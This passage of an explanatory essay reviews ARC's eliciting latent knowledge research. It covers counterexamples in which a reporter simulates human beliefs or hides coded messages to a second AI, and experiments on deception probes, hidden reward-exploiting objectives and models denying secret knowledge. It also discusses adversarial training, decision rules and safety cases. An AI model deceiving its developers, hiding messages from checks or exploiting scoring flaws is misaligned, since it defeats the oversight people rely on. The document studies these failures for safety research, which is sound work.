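| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter picks at random among the worlds that fit the footage |
| Penalize reporters that would help predict what people believe | The reporter simulates a person, but in scrambled code that no other program can reuse |
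| Reward answers that a second AI finds useful | The reporter hides messages to the second AI in its answers |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's state is similar | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding one "not" changes everything |
| Penalize reporters that use many parts of the predictor | Working out what a person will believe takes fewer parts than working out what is true |
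| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor simulates a person and stores only that person's beliefs |
| Alter the predictor's state and see whether the new answers make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and acts out the scenario that people expect |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor starts to use a new way of predicting, and the reporter simulates a person for that part |
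| Let the predictor delegate work to an AI that reasons in human terms | The predictor invents a scene that tricks this AI into doing its calculations |

The first two families earned honorable mentions. In the first, the builder rewards reporters whose answers vary when the footage looks the same with or without a theft, because only an honest reporter changes its answer.

Suppose a person who saw the footage would think there was a 5% chance of theft. The breaker replies with a bad reporter that treats the predictor's internal state as a string of random digits and uses it to answer "stolen" 5% of the time. If thefts happen in 5% of such cases, an honest reporter also says "stolen" 5% of the time, so both reporters' answers have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and earn the same reward. But the bad reporter's answers are unrelated to the actual thefts, so it misses 95% of them. It also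 does well on the training questions, because when people are sure what happened, there is only one plausible world to pick. A reader who accepts the setup can check this argument in a few minutes.

In some longer exchanges, entrants proposed to reward the reporter only for answers that a second AI could use, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers might be too hard to decode to be useful. ARC replied that the reporter could pass information through its choice of words. Entrants then restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that the footage leaves many questions open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and that the reporter could use its answers to those questions as a code. Entrants could exclude questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves open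 whether it has occurred, so the reporter could use even that answer to send a message. ARC thought this last counterexample required a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

The contest is fairly good evidence that outsiders can use the method. Most entrants proposed ideas ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The entrants had all read the same report, which probably explains part of the convergence.

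The contest is weaker evidence that outsiders would agree on who won. ARC set the problem, supplied the counterexamples and judged the entries. It admitted to making many fuzzy judgment calls and to using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also wasn't sure that its counterexample to compression was computationally possible, since the simplest version requires the compressor to list every possible world. Readers can check the logic of such a counterexample, but they must judge for themselves whether its assumptions are fair.

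We can learn very little about usefulness from the contest, because ARC judged the entries by argument and not by training reporters. Many of the counterexamples also share a premise, that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating what the predictor knows. ARC uses it against random answers and scrambled code, and again against a proposal to train on a series of increasingly careful human judges, where the reporter might learn to imitate a judge who is better than any in training but whom a clever thief could still fool. The table's nine entries are therefore not independent reasons to expect real reporters to be dishonest. If translation turned out to be simple and fast in real networks, several of these counterexamples would fail. Measuring how complex and slow translation is would therefore be more informative than collecting a tenth family of proposals.

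### How the forecasts turned out

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of what makes the problem difficult. Christiano separately estimated a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

ARC had no solution to ELK by the end of 2022, and it is debatable whether it had a clear sense of the difficulty. It could explain why dozens of training schemes might fail, but it had neither a proof of impossibility nor a single hard case that defeated every scheme. A generous grader would give ARC half credit. A LessWrong reader who ranked ARC's announcement among the most important posts of 2021 described ELK as still open in a later review. The reader valued the attention it received partly because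 it gave people a better idea of how quickly the field progresses.

Christiano's 25% forecast did better, because the event didn't happen on an ordinary reading of "major progress". If we score a forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome, where lower is better, he gets 0.0625, while someone who said 50% would get 0.25. But this is only one forecast, and events with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four.

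His 50% can't be graded, because the claim has no deadline and nobody has proved it true or false. The lack of a solution should still lower it somewhat. Suppose that, if a solution exists, there was an even chance that someone would have found it by now. Then the probability that one exists falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3.

If we think that a solvable problem would probably have taken decades anyway, the fall is much smaller.

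### From honest reporters to explanations

By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for explanations of a model's behavior instead of tricks for training a reporter. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the new plan into three challenges: defining precisely what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happened because of the explanation found.

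ARC models explanations on heuristic arguments, which are rough calculations that mathematicians find convincing without a proof. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs like 11 and 13). But around a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* is prime. If we treat the two members of a pair as independent, the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln *n*)². The sum of these probabilities over all *n* is infinite, so we should expect infinitely many twin primes.

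The third challenge became known as mechanistic anomaly detection. The SmartVault's camera normally shows a diamond because one is in front of it. If the camera shows a diamond because a thief has put up a screen, the footage looks the same but the explanation is different. A detector that picked up this difference could warn the owners without identifying what had happened.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected significant progress on the first and third challenges within six months, and saw the second as the main technical risk. That forecast was too optimistic, especially about the third. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic,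 but ARC has mostly set the work aside for now.

ARC has made more progress on estimating the probability of rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a developer who tests it on a million random inputs has about a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophe at all. ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from the model's internal workings. It first tried this on small language models, estimating how often a model would produce a particular unlikely word. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains in his talk *Low probability estimation* that methods that use the model's internal workings beat simple sampling. The team has since moved to simpler networks with random weights.

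ARC also tried to state precisely its basic assumption, the no-coincidence principle. According to this principle, whenever a computation does something very surprising, there is a reason for it that isn't much more complicated than the surprise. A version published in 2025 concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits without giving two inputs the same output. If the outputs looked random, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in *n* zeros, so of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, we would expect about 2ⁿ to have outputs that do too. For *n* = 10, that is about 1,024 out of roughly a million.

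A circuit for which this never happens would be extremely surprising. ARC conjectures that every such circuit has a reasonably short hint that lets a fast program confirm the circuit is unusual, while for 99% of random circuits no hint would make the program accept. This is still a worst-case requirement because it covers every such surprising circuit.

### Competing with sampling

According to *ARC progress update* (2025), ARC reorganized its work that year around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. ARC aims to predict a network's average behavior without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. That assumption is dangerous if an AI can tell when people are testing it.

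*A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of estimating the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 100 random numbers and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2. ARC's alternative assumes that the scores behave like independent coin tosses, so the 100 we have seen provide no information about the rest. Its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero, so the alternative is far better here. It could do badly if the scores had a hidden pattern, but ARC claims that someone could then give the estimator a description of the pattern as advice.

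ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple neural networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. In 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks. The algorithm is a real result, but people want to align trained networks, which have structure that random ones lack. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet give the explanation it wants for even the simplest trained networks. He would regard explaining the AlgZoo models as a huge milestone. These are tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, and one of the harder ones has only 432 parameters.

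The breaker's habits have shaped this program. In the contest, ARC imagined a reporter whose code was so scrambled that nobody could tell what it was doing. In the 2026 account, the same possibility is a reason not to analyze a finished network from scratch. ARC plans instead to record each new piece of structure as it appears during training. A company would have to let ARC's tools run throughout training, which is a much bigger request than handing over a finished model. Whether the precaution is worth it depends on whether ordinary training scrambles anything, which a counterexample doesn't show.

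### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become skeptical of its plan, for reasons he gives in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). His greatest worry concerns facts that a network learned from its data. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but the full explanation involves an election and US history, which are not inside the network. ARC therefore has to accept some facts without explaining them. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to" without explanation, it could miss the deception it was meant to find.

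The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A program that looks for the best explanation might use its whole budget rediscovering gravity and never explain the model's motives. Matolcsi saw no good way to direct the search towards what the model itself knows.

He raises a related problem with explanations that appeal to goals. We explain the food in a shop by saying that competent employees have the job of putting it there. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains genuine and faked footage equally well, so ARC can't rely on such explanations for the parts that matter. He also has doubts about the mathematics. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, a simple claim about grids of plus and minus ones, but ARC couldn't find any simple reason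 for it to be true. ARC is therefore more or less committed to saying that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason.

Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan roughly zero chance of success and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He remarks that with stakes this high, he would have stayed if he had thought the probability was any larger, so his number isn't a pure estimate. He still thinks the research has a decent chance of producing a useful technique along the way, and that ARC deserves credit for having a plan at all.

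One ARC researcher replied that the plan's more modest goal, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, would be valuable even if the specific applications changed. After further discussion, he conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts.

In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, wrote a longer reply. He agreed that the old position was troubling. ARC had been willing to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation, which made it hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should need one. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, it should be able to predict how much losing a queen hurts a player's chances from the rules of chess and the workings of the two players. Only facts about the outside world may remain unexplained, and ARC prefers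 these to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of the network, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which details to explain. It now hopes for one explanation about as large as the network, together with an estimator that can spend more or less time on any question. Unimportant details would stay out of the explanation, and the estimator would work them out when someone asked.

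Christiano's reply answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line better than anything ARC had said before, but it does so by expanding what the agenda has to achieve. He acknowledges that the agenda now looks a lot more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. He doesn't mention the Hadamard conjecture. Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

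Matolcsi and Christiano roughly agree on the next test. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed if a single method could explain several small networks that do different algorithmic tasks. Christiano is working towards explanations of such networks, and in *Returning to ARC* he sees a significant probability that, if the bet is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6–12 months. This forecast will be much easier to grade than ARC's 2022 forecasts, which were about "progress".

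### Do trained networks fail in the predicted ways?

Nobody has built a SmartVault, but researchers have tested smaller versions of the same problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues, including Steinhardt, tried to find out what a model knows without using any human labels that a reporter could learn to copy. They took yes-or-no questions and showed the model each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and gives each version a probability of being true. If those probabilities are *p₊* and *p₋*, the probe tries to minimize

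(*p₊* + *p₋* − 1)² + min(*p₊*, *p₋*)².

The first term penalizes the probe for giving both answers a high probability or both a low one, and the second penalizes it for giving both a probability near one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

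Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then found a counterexample, published in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). A probe can get a perfect score of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". It only has to set *p₊* = 1 and *p₋* = 0 when the word is there, and do the reverse when it isn't. So the score doesn't rank a probe that tracks truth above one that tracks some other property. They tested this on real models by adding one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, and found that probes often learned which word was there. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, probes often learned her opinion.

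This is probably the clearest case of a failure first described in theory and then found in a trained system. Varma had shared one of the ELK prizes. However, the researchers planted the distractions and made them prominent, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen without planted distractions.

Other experiments were kinder to the builder. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, which played the part of the fallible human. They measured success by the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

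(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that perfectly copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of it. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

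The strong models didn't simply imitate their supervisors, although the breaker had shown that nothing in the labels would prevent it. The researchers warn that this may not hold for future models, because human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a weak model's mistakes were for GPT-4, and because GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of correct human writing about the tasks.

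Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested something even closer to the builder's opening proposal in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. They measured accuracy by how reliably a probe ranked true statements above false ones. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost when "Bob" appeared, and 75% on questions harder than any it had seen in training. A simple anomaly detector also flagged the false answers well, though ARC still can't define an ideal detector.

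In round one of the SmartVault example, the breaker rejected the idea of training a model on easy questions and hoping it would answer hard ones honestly. The breaker was right that the labels don't guarantee honest answers to hard questions, but the approach mostly worked in these models. A researcher who had dropped the idea completely because it failed the worst-case standard would have missed something useful.

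Experiments from 2025 fit the same pattern. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. When they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. They didn't consider this good enough for a robust defense. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

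In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective. They taught it about flaws in the systems that score AI answers and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. In two of the three settings, the best way to get the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model finish it. In the third, looking inside the model worked better.

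The researchers knew the right answer in all these experiments, because they needed it to score the results. None of the experiments includes anything like the hardest SmartVault case, in which people couldn't recognize the tampering even with help. The experiments show that some of the simpler failures the breaker describes are real and that crude methods often avoid them, but they can't show whether those methods would keep working once a model's concepts go beyond ours.

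### Redwood's attempt to eliminate failures

Redwood Research tried to meet something like a worst-case standard. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue snippets of fiction, and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. They meant this as practice for situations in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, partly with a tool that suggested edits that might get past it. The team then trained the classifier on those mistakes and repeated the process.

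Even before adversarial training, the filter worked well on ordinary text. With a very cautious setting, it cut the rate of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%, or roughly one in 33,000, without much loss of quality. But that low average is little reassurance against someone deliberately looking for failures. A contractor using the tool could find one in 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Adversarial training raised the time to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

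Redwood originally aimed to build a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), the team's later assessment, reports that the system fell far short of this. Failures still turned up in random samples, adversarial training hadn't made them rarer, and some of the remaining ones were egregious. The team didn't claim to have shown that the goal was impossible, because poor choices in training could explain the result. It considered the project a valuable learning exercise but said the work had advanced alignment much less than hoped.

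Steinhardt had predicted most of this. He expected full robustness to be impossible with the techniques available, and he was right about the ones Redwood tried. He also expected that nobody could stop even a fairly restricted attacker without losing accuracy on ordinary text. The project didn't test that, because its attackers were contractors who could write almost anything. Finally, he predicted that Redwood would learn interesting things by trying, and it did, though fewer than it wanted.

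He based these predictions on experience, including his own failed attempt at a similar problem with images, and didn't need a detailed failure story. Some outside critics concluded that Redwood should have read more existing research before choosing such a hard version of the problem. They also acknowledged that researchers who do more work on paper first may dismiss ideas too easily and learn less from experiments.

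## Deciding what to build or release

A company can learn from experiments how often a training method fails today, and from counterexamples how the method might fail in worlds nobody has observed. It then has to decide whether to release the model, release a more cautious version, or wait. Each option will go well in some worlds and badly in others.

### Three actions, none of which passes

Suppose the company scores its options in three worlds. The scores are invented, and higher scores are better. They include harm to other people as well as benefits to the company.

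| Action | Easy world | Mixed world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with method A | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Release with method B | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| Delay | 40 | 40 | 30 |

In the easy world, both methods produce an honest model, and A is cheaper. In the mixed world, A sometimes fails in ways the company can catch. In the hard world, the model deceives its developers whichever method they use, and B limits the damage only slightly.

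Delay also carries risk, because someone else may release a similar system. Discussing the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues argue that if AIs that choose plans nobody understands turn out to be very effective, there may be strong incentives to build them rather than avoid them, and somebody may deploy them despite the risks.

If an action has to score at least 50 in every world, all three fail, and the company has no ranking of them. It could lower the bar until something passes. At 30, delay passes and the other two still fail. But the company would then be choosing the action with the highest minimum score, which is maximin, rather than applying a fixed standard, and it would need a reason to use maximin.

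### Maximin, regret and expected value

A's lowest score in the table is 0, B's is 10 and delay's is 30, so delay is the maximin choice. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s and set it out at length in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He counted losses instead of scores, so his version minimizes the largest loss. Wald treated a statistical problem as a game in which nature chooses the world and the statistician chooses a procedure. He admitted that nature is hardly trying to maximize the statistician's loss, but he thought it might be reasonable to act as if it were when nobody knows the probabilities.

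Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and found the rule far too pessimistic when people apply it to outcomes like the ones in this table. He complained that it can lead someone to act as if she knew nothing, however much relevant evidence she could collect. Suppose the company can get a perfect test that shows whether it is in the hard world. Without the test, it delays, and its worst score is 30. With the test, it would release in the other two worlds, but its worst score would still be 30, because it would still delay in the hard world. So under maximin the company shouldn't give up even one point for the test, though the test would gain it at least 35 points in each of the other two worlds.

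Savage suggested comparing regret instead, the same measure that gives learning programs their guarantees. The best score in the easy world is 100, so delay has a regret of 60 there. The full set is:

| Action | Easy world | Mixed world | Hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with method A | 0 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Release with method B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Delay | 60 | 35 | 0 | 60 |

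Under minimax regret, the company would choose B, because it has the smallest maximum regret. By the same rule, the test is worth up to 15 points, because it would let the company delay in the hard world and use A otherwise, cutting its largest regret from 20 to 5.

Neither rule uses the probabilities of the worlds. Expected value averages an action's scores across the worlds, weighted by probability, so the best action depends on the company's beliefs.

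| Probability of easy, mixed and hard | A | B | Delay | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 81 | 71.5 | 39 | A |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 34 | 37 | 34 | B |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 17 | 23.5 | 32 | Delay |

The company doesn't need exact probabilities to use this rule. If the easy and mixed worlds are equally likely, A is best as long as the hard world has a probability below about 43%, B is best between 43% and 65%, and delay is best above that. On these scores, two executives who put the hard world at 5% and 30% should both choose A. If they put it at 40% and 70%, the first should choose A and the second should choose delay.

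One objection is that nobody knows the probability of the hard world. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage argued that people can't really avoid having a view. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she assigned a probability to every world and maximized expected value, with outcomes scored by how much she cares about them. A company that releases with A is acting as if the hard world were fairly unlikely, even if it has never written down a number. People have disputed several of Savage's conditions, though, so the theorem won't persuade someone who rejects them.

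### Adding a hopeless world

Now suppose somebody describes a fourth world, in which another developer's AI is about to cause a catastrophe that this company can't prevent, so every action scores 0.

This shouldn't affect the company's choice, since nothing it does makes any difference in that world. But the lowest score of every action is now 0, so maximin gives a three-way tie. The rankings by largest regret and by expected value stay the same. All three actions have zero regret in the hopeless world, so their largest regrets are still 30, 20 and 60. If the hopeless world has probability *q* and the relative odds of the others don't change, every expected value is multiplied by 1 − *q*.

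A defender of maximin can fix this by breaking ties on the second-worst score, which ranks delay first again. But the fix is fragile. If B scored 1 instead of 0 in the hopeless world, the lowest scores would be 0, 1 and 0, and maximin would choose B because of a single point in a world that may be extremely unlikely.

This matters more in AI alignment than in most fields, because researchers there are trained to imagine terrible worlds. The longer they work at it, the more likely they are to describe one in which every available action scores close to 0. A company that used maximin would then choose between actions based on tiny differences in how they score in that world.

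### Every rule has an odd consequence

The mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind in *Games Against Nature* (1954). He listed ten conditions one might want a rule to meet when the probabilities are unknown, and for each rule he identified a set of conditions that only that rule meets. No rule meets all ten. The table shows the problems with three of the rules.

Suppose an insurer will pay the company 40 points in the hard world, whatever the company has done. The scores there become 40 for A, 50 for B and 70 for delay. The lowest scores across all the worlds are then 40 for A, 50 for B and 40 for delay, so a company using maximin switches from delay to B. This is strange, because the payment is the same whichever action the company takes. The payment wouldn't change the choice under regret or expected value, which depends only on the differences between actions within each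 world.

Minimax regret has a different problem, which is that adding a plan nobody will choose can change which of the other plans it picks. Suppose an employee suggests releasing the model with no safety method, which would score 120 in the easy world and 0 in the other two. This plan has a regret of 75 in the mixed world, so nobody will choose it. But it raises the best score in the easy world from 100 to 120, which adds 20 to every other plan's regret there. The largest regrets are now 30 for A and 40 for B, so the company switches from B to A.

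The third rule is a version of expected value that treats all worlds as equally likely. It gives A an average of 56.7 and B an average of 55. But the deceptive model in the hard world could fake the camera footage in either of two ways, and if the company lists these as separate worlds, the averages become 42.5 for A and 43.75 for B. B now ranks higher, although only the description has changed. A company that thinks about its probabilities can avoid this by splitting the hard world's probability between the two versions, but a company that claims to know nothing and gives every world on the list the same weight can't.

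Milnor also considered a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which weights each action's best and worst scores by how optimistic the chooser is. In this table, delay ranks first when the weight on the best score is below a third, and A ranks first when it is above. B never ranks above both of the others, because the rule leaves out the mixed world, where B is best.

Milnor's results show that not knowing the probabilities isn't enough to justify maximin, the rule of acting on the worst case. Several rules don't require probabilities, and they lead to different choices in this table. The results don't show which rule is right.

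### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The best-known attack on maximin is the economist John Harsanyi's 1975 paper, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He asks the reader to imagine living in New York and choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which has a very small chance of crashing. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, while the worst outcome of staying is a dull job, so someone following maximin would stay.

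Harsanyi thought this was plainly irrational. Someone who lived by the rule couldn't cross a street or drive over a bridge either. He objected that maximin makes the whole decision depend on the worst outcome, such as a plane crash, however improbable it is. Under maximin, the company would likewise have to delay even if it learned that the hard world had a probability of one in a million, and it would lose about 45 points in the worlds it almost certainly lives in.

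The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Harsanyi was attacking, had a good reply. Rawls never claimed that maximin was a sensible rule for choices in general. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he says that it becomes plausible in situations with three special features:

- There are strong reasons to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
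- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The flight to Chicago meets only the last of these conditions. Airlines have reliable accident statistics, and the traveler cares a lot about having a better job. So Harsanyi's example shows that maximin is a bad rule for everyday life, which Rawls accepted, but it leaves open whether maximin suits a few very unusual decisions.

Harsanyi's side can account for two of the three features in the scores themselves. Suppose the company values each point above 30 only a tenth as much as each point below it. A's scores become 37, 34 and 0, B's become 35, 34.5 and 10, and delay's become 31, 31 and 30. If the easy and mixed worlds are equally likely, delay has the highest expected value once the probability of the hard world passes about 16%, compared with 65% under the original scores. The company becomes much more cautious but keeps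 using probabilities, so it would still release if the hard world had a one-in-a-million chance.

Rawls's reply is strongest on the remaining point, the distrust of probabilities. A company has no accident statistics for models that deceive their developers, so its estimate of 10% or 60% may be little more than a guess. Harsanyi's example doesn't settle whether this uncertainty justifies extra caution, which is the question behind ambiguity aversion.

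### What the counterexample adds to the table

Before anyone described the hard world, the company's table had only two columns. Delay was worse than both kinds of release in each column, so the company had no reason to consider it. The counterexample adds the hard world as a third column. To compare the options by expected value, the company still has to estimate how probable that world is.

The discovery of a counterexample is usually weak evidence about that probability. Suppose the company thinks there's a 10% chance that method A fails badly in reality. If it does, a good team of breakers would find a convincing failure story 95% of the time. But breakers are good at this, so suppose they would also find one 80% of the time if the method were fine. After they find a story, the probability that the method fails is

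(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11.7%.

This is barely higher than before. If the same team had looked just as hard and found nothing, the probability would have dropped to about 2.7%. When almost every method fails, a company should therefore be more impressed by a method that survives than worried by one that fails. The numbers are different if a breaker finds a story that needs few assumptions or matches something the company has already seen in its own models.

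A good counterexample also shows the company what to measure, such as how much extra work it takes to explain an AI's predictions or translate what it knows. In *My research methodology*, Christiano writes that he would be thrilled if an alignment scheme depended on clearly defined, measurable quantities. Researchers could then track how those quantities change as models grow, as they already do for language model performance.

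The table shows roughly what such a measurement is worth. Suppose the company assigns a 50% probability to the hard world and 25% to each of the other two. Its best action is B, with an expected value of 43.75. With a perfect test for the hard world, it would delay half the time and release with A the other half, for an expected value of 57.5. It should therefore accept a loss of up to 13.75 points to get the test results, for example by postponing the release until they come in. A real test would be imperfect and worth less. If the company assigned the hard world a probability of 1%, even a perfect test would be worth only 0.3 points.

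Sometimes the company can't measure the danger in advance but can watch for it. The human simulator in the SmartVault story answers according to what people would believe, so developers could plant some tampering that the footage doesn't reveal and see whether the reporter mentions it. If reporters passed this check for years and then began to fail it with a new generation of models, that would be a reason to pause and investigate. Christiano and colleagues argue that studying the worst case is useful even if nobody ever solves it, partly because people who know where their best methods could fail have a better idea of what to measure and watch. They add that such work produces alternatives, so a team can adapt more quickly if experiments show that its current method is failing. It also helps people judge how far to trust techniques such as debate.

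### What ARC would do in practice

In an appendix to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues ask what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with unrealistically little preparation and asked them to cope with the risks. They would use many of the methods they knew of at once, even though most of the report explains why each one fails in some possible world.

Their plan is to train a variety of reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They would train them with different combinations of penalties, such as for complexity and slow computation. Some reporters would learn from a small amount of data prepared with extreme care, and others from data designed to be as hard as possible for a dishonest reporter. The plan would also use debate and similar techniques as far as possible to help people understand what the AI was doing. Where possible,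 some of the reporters' training data would be kept from the predictor, so that it couldn't reliably infer what the people checking it could do.

They justify the alarm rule by what is likely, although it resembles maximin in letting the most pessimistic reporter decide. If a reporter does well in training and then fails on new cases, they think it has most likely started to say what a person would believe. A person would believe that the diamond is safe, so a reporter that says otherwise is probably reflecting information that the person lacks. They note that this argument fails if anyone trains a reporter to say alarming things, or to disagree with the others for the sake of variety.

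In an invented example, ten reporters each miss half of all tampering. If their misses are independent, they all miss it together only about once in a thousand cases. If each also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, again independently, the group will stop about 9.6% of harmless actions. But the misses may not be independent. If there is a 5% chance that all ten have learned to simulate a person, the chance that they all miss a sufficiently clever theft is at least 5%, however many reporters the developers add. This is why the plan varies the training so much.

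Christiano and colleagues think it's plausible that these measures would work in practice for straightforward cases like the SmartVault. But they expect that, without more research, the measures would almost certainly fail for large models that have learned to plan and optimize for themselves. The worst-case standard excludes such judgments about how likely a method is to work in a given setting.

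The appendix shows that ARC's researchers would rely on methods that fail their own standard if they had to act. It doesn't show that they would choose to build or release an AI on that basis, because in the thought experiment somebody else has already built one. The appendix also leaves out the option to delay, which a company may still have.

### Safety cases

By 2026, developers and researchers who wanted a formal basis for these decisions often turned to the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike the worst-case standard, this definition allows some risk and lets the context rule out worlds in which a method would otherwise have to work. For example, a safety case for a model deployed without internet access doesn't have to show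 that the model would be safe with it.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Suppose the hard world has a probability of 1% and a release would cause a catastrophe there 5% of the time. If the other worlds are safe, the total risk is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, and the release passes. If the hard world has a probability of 10%, the risk is 0.5% and the release fails. Under Christiano's standard, a single counterexample would be enough to reject the same training method.

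They also want the threshold to fall as the possible harm increases. They borrow the idea from aviation, where regulators use a grid with several levels of likelihood and severity. Regulators tolerate the worst outcomes only when they are extremely improbable. An outcome in which humanity permanently loses control would therefore need a much lower threshold than one that killed a few dozen people.

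An argument that a system is safe can itself use worst-case reasoning, by showing that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, given the restrictions and monitoring around it. For this kind of argument, Clymer and colleagues assume that some of the models and users will pursue the most dangerous strategy available to them. A team of testers then tries to list those strategies and show that none of them works. The developers assume the worst about the AI's intentions but test what it can do. They therefore don't have to estimate how likely the model is to be deceptive, which nobody could do well in 2026, but they still have to estimate how likely the testers are to have missed something.

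Another kind of argument is that the AI would know if its actions were harmful and doesn't believe they are. To make this argument, developers would need the kind of honest reporter ARC was looking for, and Clymer and colleagues expect that building one will probably take fundamental research advances. A worst-case solution to ELK would be very useful, but so would a partial solution with a known failure rate.

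People who write safety cases want them to succeed, and they may overlook dangers. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", and that evaluators hear both sides as if the AI were on trial. A breaker can contribute to the risk case, but showing that the method fails in one possible world isn't enough to decide the outcome, because the evaluators must judge whether the total risk is low enough.

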